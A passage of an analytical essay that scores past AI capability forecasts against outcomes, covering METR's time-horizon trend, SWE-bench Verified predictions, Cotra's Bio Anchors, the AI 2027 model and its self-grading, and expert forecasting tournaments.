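Developers and governments can also slow the work deliberately. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks over the summer. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused more training later in September because of how its agents had behaved. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

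A two-week pause is too short to show in the data. At a doubling time of 131 days, it would set the trend back by about a tenth of a doubling, far less than the error in any one horizon. A six-month pause by every leading developer would set it back by about 1.4 doublings. If only one developer paused, the frontier might hardly change.

Past measurements contain almost no information about how likely a long pause is, so some forecasters state what they expect if nobody deliberately restrains progress, and don't try to predict the politics. This condition is also useful in forecasts of dangerous abilities, because a government that believes the forecast might restrict training. The ability may then not arrive on time, but that wouldn't mean the forecaster was wrong about the technology.

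Readers who have to plan for what will actually happen still need an unconditional probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI reaches a threshold by 2030 without a major pause and a 30% chance with one, and thinks a major pause is 30% likely:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

As with the probability of a plateau, the forecaster should publish each input separately.

A conditional forecast is testable only if the forecaster defines the condition beforehand. "Unless progress is restrained" is too vague, because almost any year will include some restraint that could excuse a miss. A better condition would be that no leading developer stops training its most capable models for more than three months. The forecast is then judged right or wrong as usual if the condition holds, and is void if it doesn't.

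A forecast that is conditional on a measured quantity, such as compute, can still be tested when that quantity differs from what the forecaster expected. Whitfill and colleagues published a web tool that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons. Suppose a forecaster expected compute to grow fourfold in a year and the time horizon to double 2.8 times, but a pause on data centres held compute growth to 2.5-fold. The same rule for converting compute into horizons would then give about 1.9 doublings. If the horizon grew by that much, the forecaster was wrong about compute but right about how horizons depend on it.

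Voiding forecasts can also bias a track record. Developers are most likely to pause when a model turns out to be unexpectedly capable or hard to control, so the voided forecasts may include some that covered the fastest progress. Forecasters who leave them out could appear well calibrated while regularly underestimating how fast AI improves. They should report how many forecasts they voided and how capable the models had become when work stopped.

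## Which kinds of forecast have come closest?

Over periods of about a year, lines fitted to recent data have come closest, although the best was one its own authors distrusted. Panels of experts and skilled forecasters did worst, at least in 2021 and 2022, when they badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and exams. Detailed models of AI development are the hardest to judge, because most of the dates they predict are still in the future and their builders keep revising them.

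### METR's trend after a year

METR's forecast of March 2025 assumed that time horizons would double every 212 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, so the trend gives:

59 × 2^(346 ÷ 212) = 183 minutes

METR measured 719 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for two other models. Its last column uses the 104-day doubling time that the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper gave for models from 2024 alone.

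| Model | Measured horizon, with 95% interval | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 20) | 2.4 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 3.1 hours | 9.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 4.1 hours | 18 hours |

The long-run trend underpredicted Opus 4.5 by one doubling and Opus 4.6 by two. Only the first miss is within the measurement error, but METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, and on private tasks alone Opus 4.6 was only 1.2 doublings above the prediction. The comparison also understates the trend's error, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was itself above the fitted line.

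Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, compared with about 2.4 times under the paper's trend. He still thought the paper had done well on what he considered its most important numbers, the long-run slope and the resulting date of 2030 for one-month tasks. The one-month forecast has not been resolved, but if growth slowed to the old pace after Opus 4.6, horizons would reach one month (167 hours) in about April 2028, some months before METR's 80% interval begins.

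The 104-day line came much closer, although Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it. Their revised figure of 143 days would have predicted only 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian later found a flat stretch of difficulty, and a forecaster who had known about it in early 2025 would also have expected the fast growth to fade.

At first, the seven-month doubling trend overestimated the 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 15 minutes, so the trend gives 37 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR measured 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Half a year later, the trend looked too slow here too. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, when the trend would have reached about one hour.

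### Three forecasts of one benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, allows a direct comparison because a fitted line, a detailed scenario and a survey all produced forecasts of its scores.

The fitted line came from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which backtested six forecasting methods on 38 language models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's training compute or release date, while others first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability and converted it into a score. For its forecast, the paper used a two-step method that goes from release date to Elo rating to benchmark score. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, ranks models by how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

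Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems, and that general-purpose agents built with little effort to get the most out of the model would solve 54%. They warned that both figures might be too low, because their method did not account for recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, six points below Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for the best agents. Their forecast for simpler agents was too low. The nearest comparison is probably the benchmark's own ranking of models in a minimal program that only runs shell commands, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected elaborate agents to lead simple ones by 33 points, but the actual lead was about seven.

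The other two forecasts were also too high. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% by the end of the year. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%. Honest solutions may have been barely able to reach the levels in all three forecasts, since faulty checks could limit even a perfect model to about 84%. On this benchmark, at least, using a formula instead of human judgement made almost no difference.

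### Bio Anchors

Some forecasters build detailed models of what causes AI progress and use them to estimate when AI will reach a milestone. The most influential early example is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

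Two of Cotra's "anchors" for the compute needed to train a transformative model were the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and the computation performed by every nervous system in our evolutionary history. The brain may perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over the roughly one billion seconds it takes to grow up. The evolutionary total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

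She put most of her probability on anchors in between. For these she guessed how large a brain-like model would be and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. She then multiplied by how long the model must act before its performance can be scored. If feedback takes an hour instead of a second, each example requires 3,600 times as much compute.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. She also projected how much compute a developer could afford. In her projection, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years up to a ceiling. She took the probability of transformative AI by a given year to be the probability that a developer could afford the required compute by then. That probability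 passed 50% in about 2050.

That date is too far off to score, but Cotra's inputs can be compared with what happened. She assumed much too little algorithmic progress, if Cunningham and colleagues are right that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Her assumption that the compute requirement halves every two and a half years makes training four times as efficient after five years, whereas tripling each year makes it 243 times as efficient. The difference equals four to five years of progress at the pace she expected after 2025. The growth in compute she assumed from 2025 also looks slow, since her assumptions about prices and spending imply that the largest training run grows about 1.9-fold a year, whereas OpenAI's total compute had been growing about fourfold a year.

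In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She now thought a lower bar would be enough, because AI that automates AI research could bring about the rest, and that models were more likely to be able to learn what they needed from quick feedback. She also cited surprisingly fast progress and a correction to her estimate of the cost of compute. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), judges most of her premises sound and attributes much of her forecast's lateness to algorithmic progress.

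Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and critic of the whole approach, argued in 2021 that the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much a very different machine will need. The results so far are consistent with his view. PaLM's training in 2022 used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the raw figure for the brain's computation over a human childhood, and PaLM was not transformative. Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only about 5%, so this isn't much evidence against her model either. Her method did give others a list of assumptions they could check separately, decades before the forecast date.

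### The model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Kokotajlo already had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, could be mistaken for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years by someone who missed its date.

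One of the project's methods for dating a "superhuman coder" extended METR's time horizons. The forecasters estimated the current horizon, the horizon such a coder would need, and the time per doubling. They gave exponential and superexponential growth roughly equal weight. In the superexponential version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so if the first takes T months, n doublings take:

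time to threshold = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

The answer never exceeds 10 × T, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, close to the value the forecasters used, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how long a simplified version of the model takes to reach tasks of ten working years (20,000 hours) from two very different starting points.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
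|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 months | 41 months |

A starting horizon 60 times shorter delays the result by more than two years under exponential growth, but by about four months under superexponential growth. This was central to a long critique that the pseudonymous blogger titotal published in June 2025. If AI's measured ability hardly affects the date, the date comes mostly from the assumed curve. titotal also objected that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that the model added a further speed-up from AI research, so even its "exponential" version was faster than exponential.

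Eli Lifland, the model's main author, agreed with some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up, but still disputed others. A serious argument supports his side. An AI that can do everything a person can would presumably succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. Kwa accepts this argument in his note for METR. It implies that growth becomes superexponential at some point, but not that it already has or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

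The project replaced the model in December 2025, but the new one has the same difficulty. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" parameter sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. According to Kwa, changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

By August 2026 the forecasters agreed that this was a major problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Disagreement about superexponential growth also led to vastly different predictions.

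They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they subtract 1 and extrapolate the excess. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the excess doubles every six months, the engineers will be twice as fast after six months, three times after a year and five times after 18 months. This avoids the question of which horizon matters, but it relies on uplift estimates that come partly from the engineers themselves.

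### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measured quantity, they divided actual progress by predicted progress, so 100% means reality kept up with the scenario. Their overall figure was about 65%. In July, a preliminary analysis with more data raised it to about 75%.

The parts varied widely:

| Quantity | Predicted | What happened |
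|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same horizon | path on the published chart | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last two rows differ because the published chart contained an error and didn't show a path the model had produced. That chart was the most widely seen picture of the forecast, and a reader who judged the forecast by it would grade it much lower than one who ran the model.

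The total also depends on how the forecasters combined the parts. Averaging first within categories gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that uplift, which matters most for whether AI will soon accelerate its own development, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that the companies' revenue, which is closer to real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

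At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to autumn 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff, so they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A grade below 100% doesn't mean the forecasters were overconfident. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027*, described it at the time as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and most of the team expected events to move more slowly. If the forecasters were well calibrated, events should lag behind such a scenario four times out of five.

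### Dates that moved back and forth

The project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the project's revision at the turn of the year put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was somewhat earlier, in late 2029. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland's date earlier by a similar amount.

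The largest change came after METR's report on Anthropic. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

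They took from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the model failed badly on its first clear test, and it erred on the slow side. The forecasters therefore tried several other methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
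|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much research work Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic and the earliest date comes from keeping only runs that were very unlikely under the model that produced them. When the forecasters also required those runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later.

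Much of the evidence for the 1.7 figure is private. One sceptic of rapid takeoff wrote that METR's report "is missing too much", Mother Jones reports. Naam also cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause it, but spending on experiments and staff still could have.

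Other forecasters responded less strongly. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He asked why people were so sensitive to a few points on one chart when the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a median that moves from 2027 to the 2030s and back within two years suggests that the earlier ranges of uncertainty were probably too narrow.

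### Panels and tournaments

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI benchmark scores up to 2025. The first results came in after a year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
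| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to nearly double. It rose sevenfold, almost to the 52% they had predicted for 2025. Google's Minerva achieved this score with extra training on scientific text, by writing out its reasoning, and by generating many answers and choosing the most common one. A forecaster extending past scores had no data on that combination of methods. The forecasters were too optimistic about scores on altered images, where no comparable advance occurred.

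The Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions on a larger scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They included experts in AI and other fields, as well as superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their answers. In 2025 the institute calculated the probability they had given to AI progress at least as fast as what occurred.

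| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress on all four questions, though experts came closer on each.

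For a smaller study, the institute asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and the median expert predicted that it would happen after 2030. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and tests suggested that it had already reached that level. The institute has surveyed a standing panel of several hundred experts since 2025, but most of the questions are about 2027, 2030 and later, so most of the panel's forecasts can't be scored yet.

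Specialists who follow AI closely have also erred in both directions. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, moved his forecast later because progress that year had not been unusually fast. He wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that automating all AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

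Greenblatt again underestimated progress, this time on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. He had expected horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now estimates about 20 times, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, and says that well over 100 is plausible. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than METR's and that this gap isn't growing quickly. A single forecast for all software tasks would have averaged over these differences.

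### Do the misses run in one direction?

Most of the forecasts that missed by a lot were too slow: METR's long-run trend, the 2021 and 2022 panels, Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, and the AI Futures Model's 4%. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data also levelled off too early. But forecasts have often been too fast. All three forecasts for the best SWE-bench scores were too high, as were *AI 2027*'s predictions for uplift and OpenAI's valuation. People who said in April 2025 that progress would be slower than in *AI 2027*, including most of its authors, were right about the following year.

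The largest overestimate of AI progress may be in practical work. Naam calculates that the real research tasks AI can reliably complete are less than a hundredth as long as the original scenario predicted, a gap of nearly seven doublings. The scenario predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months, while figures from Google and OpenAI suggest that it completes tasks that take people minutes, with 80% success. Part of that gap comes from comparing newcomers' times with experts' times, but even a tenfold correction would leave the scenario more than three doublings too high.

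Whether a forecast is too slow or too fast depends partly on the benchmark's starting score. MATH started at 7% and had room for a sudden rise, while SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and was approaching a limit. A forecaster who expects steady gains in percentage points will tend to be too slow on a benchmark like MATH and too fast on one like SWE-bench Verified, so moving every date earlier won't correct both kinds of miss.

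The forecasting record also depends on which questions forecasters choose. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. Forecasters then ask about those benchmarks, so the record contains many tests that AI was about to master and few abilities that nobody expected to improve. The same survey that overestimated SWE-bench scores underestimated AI companies' combined revenue for the same year by a factor of about two.

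### How far the record reaches

These results provide fewer independent tests than they appear to. Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament missed the same jumps on MATH and MMLU. Three forecasts failed on the same benchmark, SWE-bench, in the same year. METR's trend, the *AI 2027* model and its successor all used METR's time horizons. The record covers perhaps half a dozen separate developments, which is too few to rank the three kinds of forecasting with confidence, especially since each kind faced different questions.

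Nearly all the resolved forecasts covered three years or less. A method that predicts next year's scores well may work for reasons that will no longer apply in 2040. In the tournament, the institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of existential risk. Superforecasters and experts disagreed greatly about that risk but were about equally accurate on the early questions overall, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's long-range view.

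Long-range forecasts have changed before anyone could score them. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Those dates are 69 years apart, although both describe machines that could replace human workers, and the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The revisions show that recent progress surprised the researchers, but they aren't evidence that the new dates are right.
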